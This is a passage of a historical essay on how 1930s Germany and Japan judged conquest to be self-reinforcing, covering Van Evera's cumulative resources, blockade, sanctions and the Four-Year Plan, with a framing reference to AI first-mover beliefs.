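# Raw materials, territory and expansion: how Germany and Japan in the 1930s judged conquest to be self-reinforcing, and what that suggests about AI

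## What makes a resource cumulative, and how the belief can be tested

In the 1930s Germany and Japan set out to conquer the land around them. Each government feared that an enemy blockade could strangle its economy, and each expected a larger territory, with its own ore, oil, farmland and factories, to remove the danger. The policy rested on a broader belief that conquest reinforces itself, because what a state takes makes it stronger and so able to take more. By the end of 1945 both countries had lost everything they had taken. It is still hard to say how much of the belief was mistaken, because some of the conquests yielded a great deal before the war was lost. Some writers on artificial intelligence now hold a similar belief, that whoever first reaches a certain level of capability will gain a lead nobody else can close.

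In *Causes of War* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls a resource cumulative to the extent that it helps its owner protect or acquire other resources. One of the book's five main hypotheses is that war is more likely when resources are more cumulative.

Van Evera took the concept from the study of inequality within a single society. The political scientist Robert Dahl had asked whether people who hold more of one political resource, such as land, money, education or votes, also end up with more of the others. Inequalities are cumulative if they do, and dispersed if having more of one resource has no bearing on having more of another. A landlord in a traditional farming society can threaten to evict tenants who vote the wrong way, then use the political power he gains to keep or enlarge his land. A secret ballot weakens this link because he no longer knows how they voted.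 A literacy test for voters creates another, between schooling and political power. Dahl's best-known study, of New Haven, Connecticut, found mostly "dispersed inequalities", according to The American Prospect. Dahl also observed that conflict is sharper where inequalities are cumulative, since the outcome of each dispute affects who wins the next. Van Evera applies both points to relations between states, and to the resources themselves.

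### Utility, cost and the transfer discount

A resource's cumulativity for a state is its utility for gaining or keeping other resources (U) minus the cost of extracting it (E), which includes the cost of policing and administering the territory it comes from. If U exceeds E, the resource is cumulative. If the two are equal, holding it makes the state neither stronger nor weaker. If E exceeds U, the resource is what Van Evera calls a millstone, and the state would be stronger without it.

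Both quantities vary a good deal by place and over time. An occupier could pump Kuwaiti oil with far less policing than it would need to collect Vietnam's farm surplus. Ship timber and pitch mattered to naval power until steam replaced sail, and uranium ore had no strategic value before the nuclear age. Farmland was a better prize before nationalism made its inhabitants expensive to govern, so by the twentieth century conquest had become a worse way to secure food.

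The definition includes resources that help a state keep what it has as well as those that help it take more, and the first kind matters most for the 1930s. A coal basin or a wheat region can be cumulative without supporting another attack, provided it stops an enemy from starving the home economy into surrender. The benefit can also be indirect. American planners in the Cold War worried about Soviet bases in the Caribbean mainly because such bases could interrupt reinforcements to Europe, whose loss would have exposed North America. Van Evera remarks that this chain of reasoning has no limit. A planner who follows it can find a use for almost any territory as protection for the previous one.

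He ranks industrial capacity as by far the most cumulative resource of modern times, because military power now comes from it. Raw materials are cumulative only if losing them would substantially reduce industrial output, above all the output of war material. Bases and buffer territory are cumulative only if the military strength they provide cannot be obtained cheaply another way. Whether a resource is cumulative therefore depends partly on whether it has substitutes. If a country can buy, store or synthesise oil at tolerable cost, conquering oil is worth less than its importance to tanks and aircraft would suggest.

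A resource may also be worth much less to a conqueror than it was to its owner. Van Evera calls this gap the transfer discount. A steelworks whose staff work slowly, strike or sabotage the furnaces gives its new masters a fraction of what it gave the old ones, and the new masters have to pay for guards and officials besides. Four things move the discount:

- how strongly the conquered people want to resist;
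- what means they have of doing so, whether by arms or by working badly;
- how effective the conqueror's police methods are;
- how much local cooperation the extraction requires.

The last of these explains why two resources in the same occupied country can have very different discounts. A few engineers behind a fence can run an oil well, whereas an aircraft industry needs thousands of skilled people who mostly cooperate. Occasionally the discount is negative. Kashmir, with its Muslim majority, might cost Pakistan less to administer than it costs India, and so be worth more to Pakistan.

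Taking territory from an enemy can shift the balance of power even if the conqueror gets nothing from the territory, because the enemy loses it. This gain comes from weakening the enemy, so it does not support the idea that conquest supplies the resources for further conquest.

Scholars disagree about how large the discount is in practice. One school, which its critics call the quagmire view, holds that modern nationalism makes an advanced society more or less worthless to an occupier. Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) studies five twentieth-century empires and occupations, including the Japanese empire and German-held Western Europe, and concludes instead that ruthless invaders can repress opposition and compel a defeated industrial society to collaborate. On his account, resistance falls as the occupier becomes more ruthless, and a developed economy gives the occupier more means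 of control.

Liberman also offers a way to measure the discount, which is to divide the rate at which a conqueror extracts resources from a conquered economy by the rate at which it mobilizes its own. If the two rates are equal, cumulativity is 100 per cent. If a government turns half of its own output to war and extracts a quarter of an occupied country's output for the same purpose, cumulativity is 50 per cent. This is a sensible standard because no government gets the whole of an economy for war, at home or abroad, so it would be unfair to compare what it takes from an occupied country with that country's entire output.

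Liberman's measure is deliberately narrow, though. Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, lists what it leaves out: the cost of the fighting, sanctions by outside states, the benefit of neutralizing a hostile neighbour and the strategic value of the territory. Liberman accepts that conquest is typically unprofitable once the cost of seizing territory and the actions of rival states are counted. An occupation can therefore be profitable by his measure even if the conquest as a whole was a disaster for the conqueror.

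### Easy conquest, balancing and an invented example

How much a state gains from extra strength depends on two conditions outside the conquered territory. The first is how easy it is to attack. When conquest is hard, a resource advantage is of little use, because its owner cannot turn it into more territory and does not need it to defend what it has. When conquest is easy, a slight advantage can become a large one. For example, a state that becomes 15 per cent stronger than a previously equal rival would win a war if attackers needed only a 10 per cent edge, but would have gained almost nothing if they needed three times their victim's strength.

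The other condition is balancing, meaning that other states arm or form alliances against the one that is growing. Van Evera lists it as one of the things that can make a conquest a burden. Rome's victims never formed a coalition that could offset Rome's growth. Modern communications have made such coalitions easier to arrange, so military gains now bring diplomatic losses more quickly. *Vassals can be good for you*, Times Higher Education's sceptical review of Liberman's book, recounts how Soviet domination of Eastern Europe led to the creation of NATO and a costly arms race.

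In an invented example, two rivals each have an economy of 100. One of them seizes a region of 40 from a third state. It gains 20 in usable output and spends 5 on policing, so it now has 115. In Liberman's terms, each unit of the region is worth half a unit of the home economy, or 37.5 per cent of a unit after policing. The seizure alarms a country with an economy of 60, which then joins the other side.

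| Situation | Conqueror | Rival side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the seizure | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| After the seizure, nobody reacts | 115 | 100 | 1.15 |
| After the seizure, the rival gains an ally of 60 | 115 | 160 | 0.72 |
| The same, with no transfer discount and free policing | 140 | 160 | 0.88 |

The region was cumulative by the U − E test, since it brought in 20 and used up 5, but the conqueror is still far worse off against its rival than when it began. Any new ally for the rival worth more than 15 would have outweighed the gain. Even perfect exploitation of the region would have left the conqueror worse off, as the last row shows. A conqueror gets only part of its new territory's value, while a willing ally brings an economy that its own government already knows how to run. Real allies hold back, quarrel and arrive late, so the full 60 is a generous estimate, but the ally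 in this example would have to withhold three quarters of its strength for the conqueror to break even.

Timing can change this conclusion. The ratio is 1.15 between the seizure and the alliance, and if conquest is easy, the conqueror may be able to defeat its rival before the ally commits itself. The belief that conquest is self-reinforcing is therefore most plausible when attacks succeed fast and coalitions form slowly. The search for secure supplies, however, was meant to prepare for a long war, where the belief is least plausible.

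Van Evera expects competition to be fiercer where resources are cumulative. States can be relaxed about losing a dispute if the loss won't hurt their chances in the next one. Where each loss makes the next more likely, they try harder to expand, resist others' expansion more stubbornly, and destroy what they cannot hold, as retreating armies do when they burn the land behind them. In his 2018 lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, he says that when an enemy's small gains can snowball, states have to oppose every gain.

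Governments act on what they believe, so an exaggerated belief that resources are cumulative produces the same rivalry as a correct one. The belief may also defeat itself, because rivals who share it have strong reason to balance against an expanding state, which lowers the value of conquest. American resistance to German and Japanese expansion rested on the same belief that drove the expansion, because Americans feared what the two powers could do with the resources of Western Europe and East Asia.

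### Testing the belief

Cumulativity is misperceived when people believe a resource would give its holder more or less than it in fact would. Van Evera thinks states have overstated cumulativity more often than not, but he bases this judgement on scattered evidence. His case studies test three of his five hypotheses, on first-move advantages, shifts in relative power and easy conquest, but not the one on cumulative resources. He observes that arguments over the subject have been "a muted contest of buried assumptions", which is partly why scholars had given it so little attention.

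His general method would not show whether the belief was true anyway, because he studies what happens when leaders believe that some condition holds. He reasons that real conditions affect policy only through beliefs about them. This method can show whether a belief in cumulative resources makes war more likely, but testing the belief itself calls for something closer to bookkeeping. Cumulativity is also hard to separate from easy conquest, which raises it and, in his theory, causes war in its own right. A state that overran its neighbours quickly and then faced a hostile coalition fits both hypotheses, and one such case cannot show which of them explains the war.

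The choice of cases can bias the answer too. Brooks points out that Liberman's sample contains only countries that an invader managed both to conquer and to start exploiting. It leaves out populations that fought hard enough to keep the invader out, and those populations would probably have been hard to exploit as well. Germany's success in drawing resources from France is thus a poor guide to what it would have drawn from Britain. A test should therefore also count ventures that stalled or failed, including those where the conqueror reached the resource but got little out of it.

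With that precaution, four questions can be put to every German and Japanese case.

- What did the planners expect to gain? The best evidence comes from before the event, since it is easy afterwards to describe a windfall as a plan, or a failed plan as mere propaganda.
- What did the occupier extract, net of what it spent on holding and running the territory? This is net extraction, the U − E of the definition in material form, and gross shipments can overstate it badly.
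- What would trade, stockpiles or synthetic substitutes have supplied instead, and at what price? Only the difference can be credited to conquest. The answer depends on the state of world trade, and Liberman argues that protectionism makes expansion more tempting because a country that trades little has little trade to lose.
- How did rivals react? Embargoes, rearmament and new alliances belong in the account when the conquest provoked them. Some would have come regardless, and separating the two is usually the least certain step in the whole calculation.

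## How blockade and depression persuaded German and Japanese planners

German and Japanese planners based their expectations of conquest largely on their explanation of Germany's defeat in 1918. Many attributed it to enemy control of the food, metals and oil needed for a long war. The trade crisis of the 1930s then persuaded them that they could not count on buying these supplies even in peacetime.

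### The blockade of 1914–1919

Britain and France cut Germany off from the oceans in August 1914. Mines, submarines and coastal guns made it too dangerous to watch German ports at close range, so the Royal Navy patrolled the exits from the North Sea, stopped merchant ships there and sent suspect cargoes to British ports for inspection. Germany's merchant fleet disappeared from the oceans within a week (Kramer 2020, *Naval Blockade (of Germany)*). At first the Allies mainly stopped goods for military use. In March 1915, after Germany declared the waters around Britain a military area, they began trying to stop all goods.

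For about two years, many goods still reached Germany through neutral countries. Exports from New York to Germany fell from 90.7 million dollars in the year before the war to 5.8 million in its first year, while exports to Denmark, Norway and Sweden rose from 20 million to 104 million. Dutch farmers sold their produce to Germany, and the Netherlands imported food from overseas to replace it. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted to a secret meeting of politicians that Germany would have lost the war in early 1916 without such supplies. Britain persuaded the Dutch to limit their exports that autumn, and the United States joined the economic war in 1917. By 1918 Germany's imports had fallen to about a fifth of their pre-war volume.

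In December 1918 the Reich Health Office blamed the blockade for 762,796 civilian deaths. According to Kramer, later estimates of deaths from hunger and related disease range from 478,500 to 800,000. The historian Nicholas Mulder, interviewed by Bashir (2023) in *The Rise of Sanctions as a Tool of Modern War*, thinks German propaganda inflated the official figure and puts the most responsible estimate at 300,000 to 400,000.

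Some historians doubt that the blockade did much harm to civilians. Cox (2013) tested this in *War, Blockades, and Hunger*, using about 590,000 measurements of German schoolchildren from 1914 to 1924. After allowing for age, sex, class and region, she found that children in 1918 were on average 1.8 centimetres shorter than children in 1914. Weight was lowest in 1919. Working-class children suffered most. They also recovered fastest, probably because foreign food aid went to them first.

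The measurements are strong evidence that children went hungry, but weaker evidence about why, because hunger stunts growth whether a blockade or domestic food policy causes it. Kramer puts much of the blame on Germany's war economy. Two thirds of the men who worked on farms joined the army, which also took the horses. Price ceilings led farmers to hold food back or sell it privately, so the cities starved while the countryside ate fairly well. He concludes that causes inside Germany probably reduced the food supply more than the loss of imports did.

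The naval blockade caused only part of Germany's loss of imports in the First World War. Russia had supplied between a fifth and a quarter of Germany's imported wheat and almost half of its imported bran, which fed livestock. The British Empire had supplied almost half of the seeds for vegetable oil. Both were at war with Germany and would not have sold to it even if the sea had been open. Countries that were enemies by 1917 had also bought 5.7 billion of Germany's 10 billion marks of exports in 1913, and without exports Germany could not easily pay for what neutrals were willing to sell.

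Kramer argues that the shortage of raw materials did more than hunger to decide the First World War. Germany had imported 90 per cent of its oil before 1914. Occupying Romania replaced some of the lost imports, but in October 1918 Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded an army group, warned that the air force would be grounded within two months if Romanian petrol stopped.

The Allies did not fully lift the blockade until July 1919, months after the armistice, which is partly why Germans remembered it as an act of cruelty. Howard regards this last phase as a major cause of continuing malnutrition and death. Kramer agrees that working-class families in the cities suffered famine conditions, but points out that the German army held one and a half million tons of food at the time.

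### What German planners concluded

After the war, German experts argued that the country must never again depend on supplies an enemy could cut off. The Nazi regime studied the experience closely and drew two policies from it. Germany would replace imports with domestic production, including synthetic oil and rubber, and it would build a larger economic bloc whose resources it controlled. The second policy was a harsher version of *Mitteleuropa*, a wartime scheme for German economic leadership of central Europe.

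The first policy had a successful precedent in the First World War. Before the war, Germany imported all its saltpetre, a nitrate needed for explosives and fertiliser, from Chile. German chemists had just learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and the government guaranteed high profits to the firm that could do it on a large scale. By the end of 1915, industry was making 90 per cent of the nitrogen needed for explosives and 70 per cent of what farmers wanted. Germany also managed its metals better than expected. Pre-war planners had thought stocks of rubber and non-ferrous metals in the Ruhr would last three months, but in 1918 the country still had enough non-ferrous metal for at least another year of munitions.

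German planners could have concluded instead that they should avoid fighting the countries that supplied them. Kramer objects to the word "blockade" because it let German writers describe their enemies' refusal to sell as unfair. On that view, Germany's problem was its dependence on imports rather than its choice of enemies.

German and Japanese planners had some reason to distrust the world market. At a conference in Paris in June 1916, the Allies declared that they would control trade in raw materials after the war and discriminate against *Mitteleuropa*. The plan lapsed when the German empire collapsed and the Americans opposed it. But Maiolo, in *What was the Relationship between Military Power and International Order*, argues that the victors kept the same power in a less visible form. They had the navies, the credit and most of the raw materials for sale, and under Article 16 of the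 League of Nations Covenant they could use them against any state judged an aggressor. These sanctions were a peacetime version of the blockade, which before 1914 had been an act of war.

Maiolo also describes how the meaning of "armament" widened. The German general Georg Thomas, who wrote on the war economy, distinguished arms in breadth, meaning forces ready to fight, from arms in depth, meaning the capacity of a whole economy to keep them fighting. By the second measure, interwar studies found that only the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could wage a total war successfully.

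### Japan's total-war officers

Japan was on the winning side of the First World War and fought only a limited war, but its officers paid close attention to the defeated powers. Aizawa, in *The Shock of the First World War*, notes that the war lasted far longer and consumed far more men and material than anyone had predicted. In *Japan Prepares for Total War*, the historian Michael Barnhart suggests that the lesson Japan drew from Germany's collapse may have been the most significant of any country's in the long run. The lesson was that future wars would be protracted, and that a country that relied on others for its war material would lose.

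Nagata Tetsuzan was the officer most closely associated with this view. He had spent seven years in Sweden, Denmark and Germany during and after the war, according to *Planning for War*, and was regarded as the "brains" of the army until his murder in 1935. Until Ugaki Kazushige became army minister in 1924, the idea had little institutional support, and the Ministry of Agriculture and Commerce handled what remained of mobilization planning. Ugaki revived the Munitions Bureau, set up an Equipment Bureau inside his ministry and, as Barnhart recounts, put Nagata in charge of its Mobilization Section. Officials who wanted to reform the state allied with these officers, since planning for total war would give the government far more control over industry.

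Self-sufficiency was harder to imagine for Japan than for Germany, because the home islands had so few raw materials. The Asian mainland was the obvious place to look for them, and the officers who seized Manchuria in 1931 saw it as a source of materials and a site for heavy industry. Some early planners also saw that fighting in China might lead the United States to withhold the machine tools and other supplies Japan needed to build up its industry. To prepare for self-sufficiency, Japan therefore needed years of peace with the United States, the country it depended on most.

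### Trade barriers and the shortage of foreign currency

In the 1920s the need for an empire seemed less pressing. Germany's leading statesmen expected to recover as an industrial power within a world economy that Britain, France and the United States dominated. Japanese governments sought regional leadership within the same order. Maiolo thinks this might have lasted without the Depression. Japan returned to the gold standard in January 1930, just as the system was failing, and the disastrous results helped lead to the seizure of Manchuria.

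Countries now protected their home markets. The United States raised its already high duties with the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930. Britain and its dominions agreed at Ottawa in 1932 to favour one another's goods over those of outsiders. Konkel (2023) says in *Building Blocs* that the "haves", the countries well supplied with resources at home or in their colonies, were the first to close their doors, despite what they said about free trade.

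Markets did not close completely. *Prophet of a Partitioned World* (Derman 2020) cites figures showing that between 1928 and 1938 the share of British exports going to the empire rose from 44 to 50 per cent, and the empire's share of British imports rose from 30 to 42 per cent. The shift was larger in Japan's trade with its colonies and in Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe and Latin America. Germany and Japan were therefore building their blocs at least as fast as Britain was building its own.

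Raw materials were plentiful. In ChinaTalk's interview *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, Mulder points out that the slump made oil, coal, iron ore and scrap metal extremely cheap, which tempted Germany and Japan to rely even more on imports. The difficulty was paying for them. A country could buy abroad only with gold, credit or foreign currency earned from exports. Credit had dried up, tariffs held exports down, and the "have-nots" were chronically short of dollars and sterling.

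Rearmament made the shortage worse. According to Maiolo's figures, Germany was spending 11 per cent of its national income on the military by 1936. Its arms factories needed imported ore, and to pay for it the government had to export steel that could have gone into tanks and ships. Any German government would have had some foreign-exchange problems in the Depression, but an armament programme of this size turned them into a constant emergency.

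How exposed the two countries were varied a good deal from one material to another.

- **Oil.** Germany's pre-1914 import share of 90 per cent left it with little domestic production to build on, though it had coal from which to make fuel. Japan had practically no oil in the home islands.
- **Iron ore.** Before 1914 Germany had ample ore, but about 65 per cent of the domestic supply came from Lorraine, which it lost to France in 1919. Japan imported both ore and scrap iron.
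- **Rubber.** Neither country had the climate to grow it, so all their natural rubber came from abroad.
- **Non-ferrous and alloying metals.** Tungsten, which hardens tool steel, came mostly from East and Southeast Asia, and more than half of the world's supply from two Chinese provinces. About 85 per cent of the world's manganese ore, without which good steel cannot be made, came from India, the Soviet Union and Brazil.
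- **Food.** Estimates of how much of its food Germany imported before 1914 range from 10 per cent to a third. An expert commission in 1914 put it at 20 per cent of calories but 42 per cent of fats, and fats remained the weak point. Japan supplemented its own rice harvest with rice from its colonies in Korea and Taiwan.

A blockade would therefore have hurt the two countries differently. Germans could have eaten less meat and lived mainly on their own grain and potatoes, as some nutritionists had recommended in 1914, but the Japanese could not have supplied their navy with oil by changing their habits.

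### From vulnerability to empire

Several older ideas about size and power helped make a shortage of oil or manganese seem like a reason for conquest. Since the 1870s many Europeans had worried about what they called the "American danger". The United States had become a single continent-wide market with its own food, fuel and raw materials, and they feared that no ordinary European state could compete with it. Some proposed uniting Europe and joining it to colonial Africa. The First World War seemed to confirm that a few giant economic blocs would dominate the future.

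The model was less self-sufficient than its admirers thought. Konkel shows that no industrial power had enough manganese or tungsten of its own, and the American deposits were mostly poor and expensive to work. Neither metal had a substitute, so even a bloc the size of a continent could run short of one and have to stop making steel. The two most important sources of manganese ore were in central India and the Caucasus, both far outside any bloc that Germany could have formed in central Europe.

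Adolf Hitler had adopted the comparison with America by 1928, when he dictated an unpublished sequel to *Mein Kampf* that historians call the Second Book. He argued that Germany's land could not feed its growing population at the standard of living Americans enjoyed. He thought exporting manufactured goods to pay for food would make the country dependent on foreign markets and bring it into conflict with Britain, so he wanted land in eastern Europe, at Russia's expense. In September 1941, with German armies deep in the Soviet Union, he told the German ambassador to Vichy France that Europe would soon supply all its own raw materials and no longer need world trade.

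The journalist Ferdinand Fried, the pen name of Friedrich Zimmermann, made a more economic case for blocs. In *The End of Capitalism* (1931) and *Autarky* (1932), he claimed that the industrialization of the rest of the world was destroying the old exchange of European manufactured goods for overseas raw materials. He predicted that the world economy would pass from free trade through economic nationalism to a system of "great spaces", each made up of several countries. Because he presented this change as inevitable and worldwide, a German bloc could seem like an adjustment to it rather than an act of aggression. Derman finds that Fried's writings anticipated and inspired Nazi propaganda for German domination of Europe.

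Fried's evidence did not fully support his argument. He treated the Ottawa agreements as proof that the British Empire was closing itself off, but they affected British trade less than he suggested. The international division of labour did not change dramatically between the wars either. At the time, the statistical department of the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, wrote memoranda refuting both books, and the liberal economist Wilhelm Röpke called autarky a worn-out slogan in January 1933. Röpke was still attacking Fried's theory in the Swiss press in 1941.

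### Mulder's argument about sanctions

The League of Nations first used large-scale economic sanctions in November 1935, a month after Italy invaded Ethiopia. Member states cut much of their trade with Italy but did not embargo oil, because the United States would not take part. The sanctions did not save Ethiopia, but Mulder argues in *The Economic Weapon* (2022) that they had a large effect on Germany and Japan, whose governments saw how the same measures might be used against them.

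Mulder's most direct evidence comes from Germany. The Reich Defence Council, which oversaw war planning, met in early December 1935, a few weeks after sanctions on Italy began. Mulder told ChinaTalk that in the meetings that winter, council members repeatedly said Germany should study what was happening to Italy and become able to withstand a blockade. They called the goal *Rohstofffreiheit*, "raw materials freedom". The Four-Year Plan followed in 1936. On this account, sanctions meant to discourage aggression gave states that feared them a reason to seize supplies before someone cut them off. Mulder thinks a state could become completely self-sufficient only through conquest, so the pursuit of self-sufficiency made war more likely and more brutal.

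He also uses a distinction drawn by the Italian economist Luigi Einaudi. Autarchy, spelled with *ch*, is a state's freedom to govern itself, while autarky, with a *k*, is its ability to live on its own resources. A government can lose autarchy by pursuing autarky, because the measures self-sufficiency requires close off its other choices.

Timing is the main difficulty for this argument. German experts had called for self-sufficiency at the end of the First World War, Fried had made it fashionable by 1932, and Japanese officers seized Manchuria four years before anyone imposed sanctions on Italy. Mulder accepts that German worries about blockade came first, and that some kind of war with Nazi Germany was probably inevitable. So he can claim only that sanctions sped up a policy already under way. The dating of the Four-Year Plan complicates even that claim. Mulder places it in the spring of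 1936, while sanctions were still in force, but Maiolo dates its adoption to August, after the League had lifted them. A shortage of foreign currency would also have pushed Germany towards substitutes that year, even without Italy's example.

The timing alone would not prove that planners had sanctions in mind, but the Defence Council's records show that they did. It is harder to say how different German policy would have been without sanctions. In *Nicholas Mulder*, a largely favourable review of the book, Frei says it explains too little about how the state and private business were entangled and about the role of collective security. The first omission matters in Germany's case because the chemical firm IG Farben stood to gain from synthetic fuel subsidies, which gave it its own reason to favour self-sufficiency.

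### The case for buying raw materials

Officials in the "have" countries, and many economists who worked with the League, thought the "have-nots" had misdescribed their problem. Producers had more ore, cotton and rubber than they could sell. In the view of these officials and economists, tariffs, currency controls and lost credit kept Germany and Japan from buying, and the remedy was to remove those barriers. A League committee on raw materials, which reported in 1937, also treated payment as a more serious obstacle than the lack of colonies.

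The "have-nots" had a partial answer. Konkel describes how imperial powers often gave their own nationals lower prices and restricted foreigners' right to prospect for, mine and ship minerals. Some countries that advised freer trade had also just raised their own tariffs. These complaints supported a demand for fairer terms of trade, but they did not establish that a conqueror would get the same materials more cheaply once it had paid for the army and the police.

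The stronger objection to relying on trade was that a seller could become an enemy. No trade agreement would have kept American oil flowing to Japan once the two countries were at war. The force of this objection depended on which wars a government meant to fight. Germany could have bought most of what it needed, as it had before 1914, if it had intended to stay at peace with Britain and France. But a government that meant to overturn the settlement of 1919 by force had to expect another blockade. It could still have built up stocks while prices were low in the early 1930s, but rearmament was already competing for the foreign currency this required.

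## Germany's Four-Year Plan: substitution and stockpiles at home

By 1936 Germany could not earn enough foreign currency to pay for both its food imports and its arms programme. Hjalmar Schacht, president of the Reichsbank and minister of economics, had put off the choice between them for two years. Under his New Plan of September 1934, the government restricted imports to food and materials for armaments, and bought them where it could from countries that took German goods in return. This gave rearmament priority for the available currency, but the historian Richard Evans notes in *Autarky* that the cuts to other imports soon caused shortages that also delayed rearmament.

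The government then split over what to do. Schacht and the price commissioner, Carl Friedrich Goerdeler, wanted to spend less on arms and move away from self-sufficiency, according to doc.surf's *Four Year Plan*. Hermann Göring, whom Hitler had made commissioner for raw materials that spring, wanted the opposite. In May 1936, according to Nuremberg trial records in the Mazal Library, he rejected any limits based on orthodox finance and wanted officials to judge every measure "from the standpoint of an assured waging of war". Hitler hesitated for months before taking Göring's side in August.

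### Hitler's memorandum of August 1936

Hitler set out his decision in a secret memorandum, published in English as *Hitler's Confidential Memo on Autarky (August 1936)*. It ends by requiring the army to be ready for deployment, and the economy to be ready for war, within four years.

As in 1928, Hitler argued that Germany's land could not feed its people, and he now added that competition abroad left little room to export more. He saw the "final solution", meaning a lasting answer to these shortages, in more living space or new sources of raw materials and food. The political leadership would have to provide it "one day". Until then Germany needed a "temporary easing", so he demanded complete self-sufficiency wherever it was feasible. The foreign currency this saved would pay for food and for the materials Germany could not make.

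Hitler rejected stockpiling as an alternative. He thought a country would do better to enter a war with full ammunition depots and no copper than with plenty of copper and empty depots. He claimed that no state could store enough for a war of more than about a year, and that leaders who tried would deserve to be hanged for withholding metal from the shell factories. He thought foreign currency reserves equally useless, because Germany had been unable to turn its large foreign assets into fuel, rubber, copper or tin during the First World War. He was right about currency for a country under blockade, but his argument against stocks made sense only if the first months would decide the war, or if Germany could find more metal after using up its shells.

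Judging by Hitler's replies, critics had told him that pig iron made from German ore would cost more, because German ore contained 26 per cent iron and Swedish ore 45 per cent. They had also objected that the blast furnaces would have to be converted and that the methods for making synthetic rubber were not yet settled. Hitler called the cost "quite irrelevant", arguing that expensive German tyres were better than cheap foreign ones that nobody had the currency to buy. He said the state would do the work if private industry would not. He also wanted the death penalty for economic sabotage, and a law making all Jews liable for any damage that individual Jews did to the economy.

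The argument about tyres is stronger than it looks, because a buyer without foreign currency cannot take advantage of a low world price. But rearmament was using up Germany's foreign currency, and Schacht had proposed slowing rearmament.

In 1944 Hitler gave a copy of the memorandum to Albert Speer, his armaments minister. According to Speer's note on it, also in the Mazal Library, Hitler said he had written it because of the Economics Ministry's lack of understanding and opposition from business. Many businessmen remained unconvinced after Göring took charge of the Four-Year Plan in autumn 1936. That December, *Germany's Four Year Plan* (The Press, 1936) reported that Hitler had arrived unexpectedly at one of Göring's meetings with industrialists to urge them to do their duty. Göring's new organization sidelined Schacht, who had left the Economics Ministry by early 1938.

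### Fuel and rubber from coal

German chemists knew two ways of turning coal into liquid fuel. Coal contains much less hydrogen than petrol does, so both methods have to raise the proportion of hydrogen.

In the Bergius process, workers mix ground coal with heavy oil and a catalyst, then heat the paste with hydrogen to more than 400 degrees Celsius at a pressure of at least 200 atmospheres. The large molecules in the coal break up and combine with the hydrogen to form oils, which a refinery can turn into petrol. The Fischer–Tropsch process first breaks the coal down completely, by reacting steam with hot coke to produce carbon monoxide and hydrogen. The plant removes the sulphur from these gases and passes them over a cobalt catalyst at about 200 degrees, where they join into chains of carbon and hydrogen that yield diesel oil and waxes as well as petrol.

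Synthetic rubber, which IG Farben called buna, also started from coal. An electric furnace turned coke and lime into calcium carbide, which produced acetylene gas when water was added. Chemists converted the acetylene into butadiene in several steps, then linked the butadiene molecules into long, elastic chains.

All three processes used coal as a raw material and for heat and power, and the plants needed a lot of steel, especially for the high-pressure vessels. The plants reduced Germany's need for foreign currency but increased its need for miners, builders, coal and steel, which rearmament was already using up.

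Hitler complained that Germany was producing 700,000 or 800,000 tonnes of petroleum a year when it could already have been producing 3 million. He wanted the fuel programme finished in 18 months. Evans reports that petroleum output rose by 63 per cent between 1936 and 1938. Applied to Hitler's figures, that increase would give roughly 1.1 to 1.3 million tonnes, less than half of the 3 million. Synthetic petroleum output rose by 69 per cent between 1937 and 1939, but the army still had to restrict vehicle use because it was short of fuel.

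Synthetic rubber (buna) was further behind. Hitler thought Germany could already have been making 70,000 or 80,000 tonnes a year, but in 1938 buna met only 5 per cent of domestic consumption. Artificial fibres did better, making up 43 per cent of the material in military uniforms by 1939.

### Low-grade ore at Salzgitter

After Germany lost Lorraine, its steel firms replaced the ore from there mainly by buying from Sweden. In 1938 Swedish ore made up just over half of iron ore imports by value, and much of it travelled by rail to Narvik in Norway and then by ship across the North Sea. About 30 per cent of imports came from countries and colonies that had been on the enemy side in the First World War.

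The only large deposits in Germany that could replace much of this ore lay around Salzgitter, west of the Harz mountains. According to Donges (2024), in *Import Dependence and Strategic War Planning*, private firms had surveyed them but invested little because the ore was poor and took large amounts of coking coal to smelt. Blast furnaces in the Ruhr, the centre of the steel industry, could also use only a little of it without expensive alterations.

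In 1937 the government set up a state company, the Reichswerke "Hermann Göring", and forced private firms to sell it most of their ore deposits at Salzgitter. The company was to mine the ore and build its own steelworks nearby. Albert Vögler and Ernst Poensgen, who ran the largest steel firm, Vereinigte Stahlwerke, feared a new competitor. Hermann Röchling, a steelmaker in the Saar, supported the scheme, so the industry did not resist as a group. Salzgitter also had a military advantage over the Ruhr, which was close to the French border. The General Staff's war games that year assumed that Germany might lose the Ruhr or see its production badly disrupted.

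| Year | Iron ore imported (million tonnes) | Iron ore mined in Germany (million tonnes) | Pig iron produced (million tonnes) | Average price of imported ore (Reichsmarks per tonne) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 17.0 | 4.8 | 13.2 | 18.6 |
| 1933 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 12.8 |
| 1934 | 8.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 10.6 |
| 1935 | 14.1 | 5.3 | 12.8 | 8.8 |
| 1936 | 18.5 | 6.7 | 15.3 | 9.4 |
| 1937 | 20.6 | 7.8 | 16.0 | 10.8 |
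| 1938 | 21.9 | 12.3 | 18.0 | 12.9 |

Germany nearly doubled its own iron ore mining in two years, according to these figures from Donges, but it remained far short of the 20 to 30 million tonnes in Hitler's memorandum. The imported share of ore fell from 73 to 64 per cent by weight between 1936 and 1938. Measured by iron content, the imported share was higher, because German ore was poorer. The amount imported also kept growing, because the arms programme needed more steel every year.

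The extra mining saved little foreign currency. Germany mined 5.6 million tonnes more ore in 1938 than in 1936. At the 1938 import price, the same weight of foreign ore would have cost about 72 million Reichsmarks, or 1.3 per cent of the country's import bill. A smaller quantity of rich foreign ore would have yielded as much iron, although large new orders might have pushed up the price. The case for Salzgitter therefore rested on its value as insurance against an interruption in supply. In 1936–37 Vereinigte Stahlwerke had enough ore in stock for only one or two months.

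In the spring of 1940, fighting at Narvik stopped ore shipments through the port while ice in the Baltic closed the alternative route. Ruhr firms had previously taken much less Salzgitter ore than their contracts allowed. They had begun asking for more in January, and by the summer they were taking more than the contracts specified. Donges concludes that domestic ore prevented a larger fall in steel production.

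The emergency was too short to show whether Germany could have managed this way for years. Shipments from Narvik resumed, and the defeat of France restored Germany's access to the Lorraine mines. Domestic ore production then fell from 16.2 million tonnes in 1940 to 10.7 million in 1943, partly because mining poor ore used too many workers. Donges finds that labour and coking coal, rather than ore, limited wartime steel production. Labour shortages in the coal mines also held back synthetic fuel production.

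### Copper, tin and the metals study

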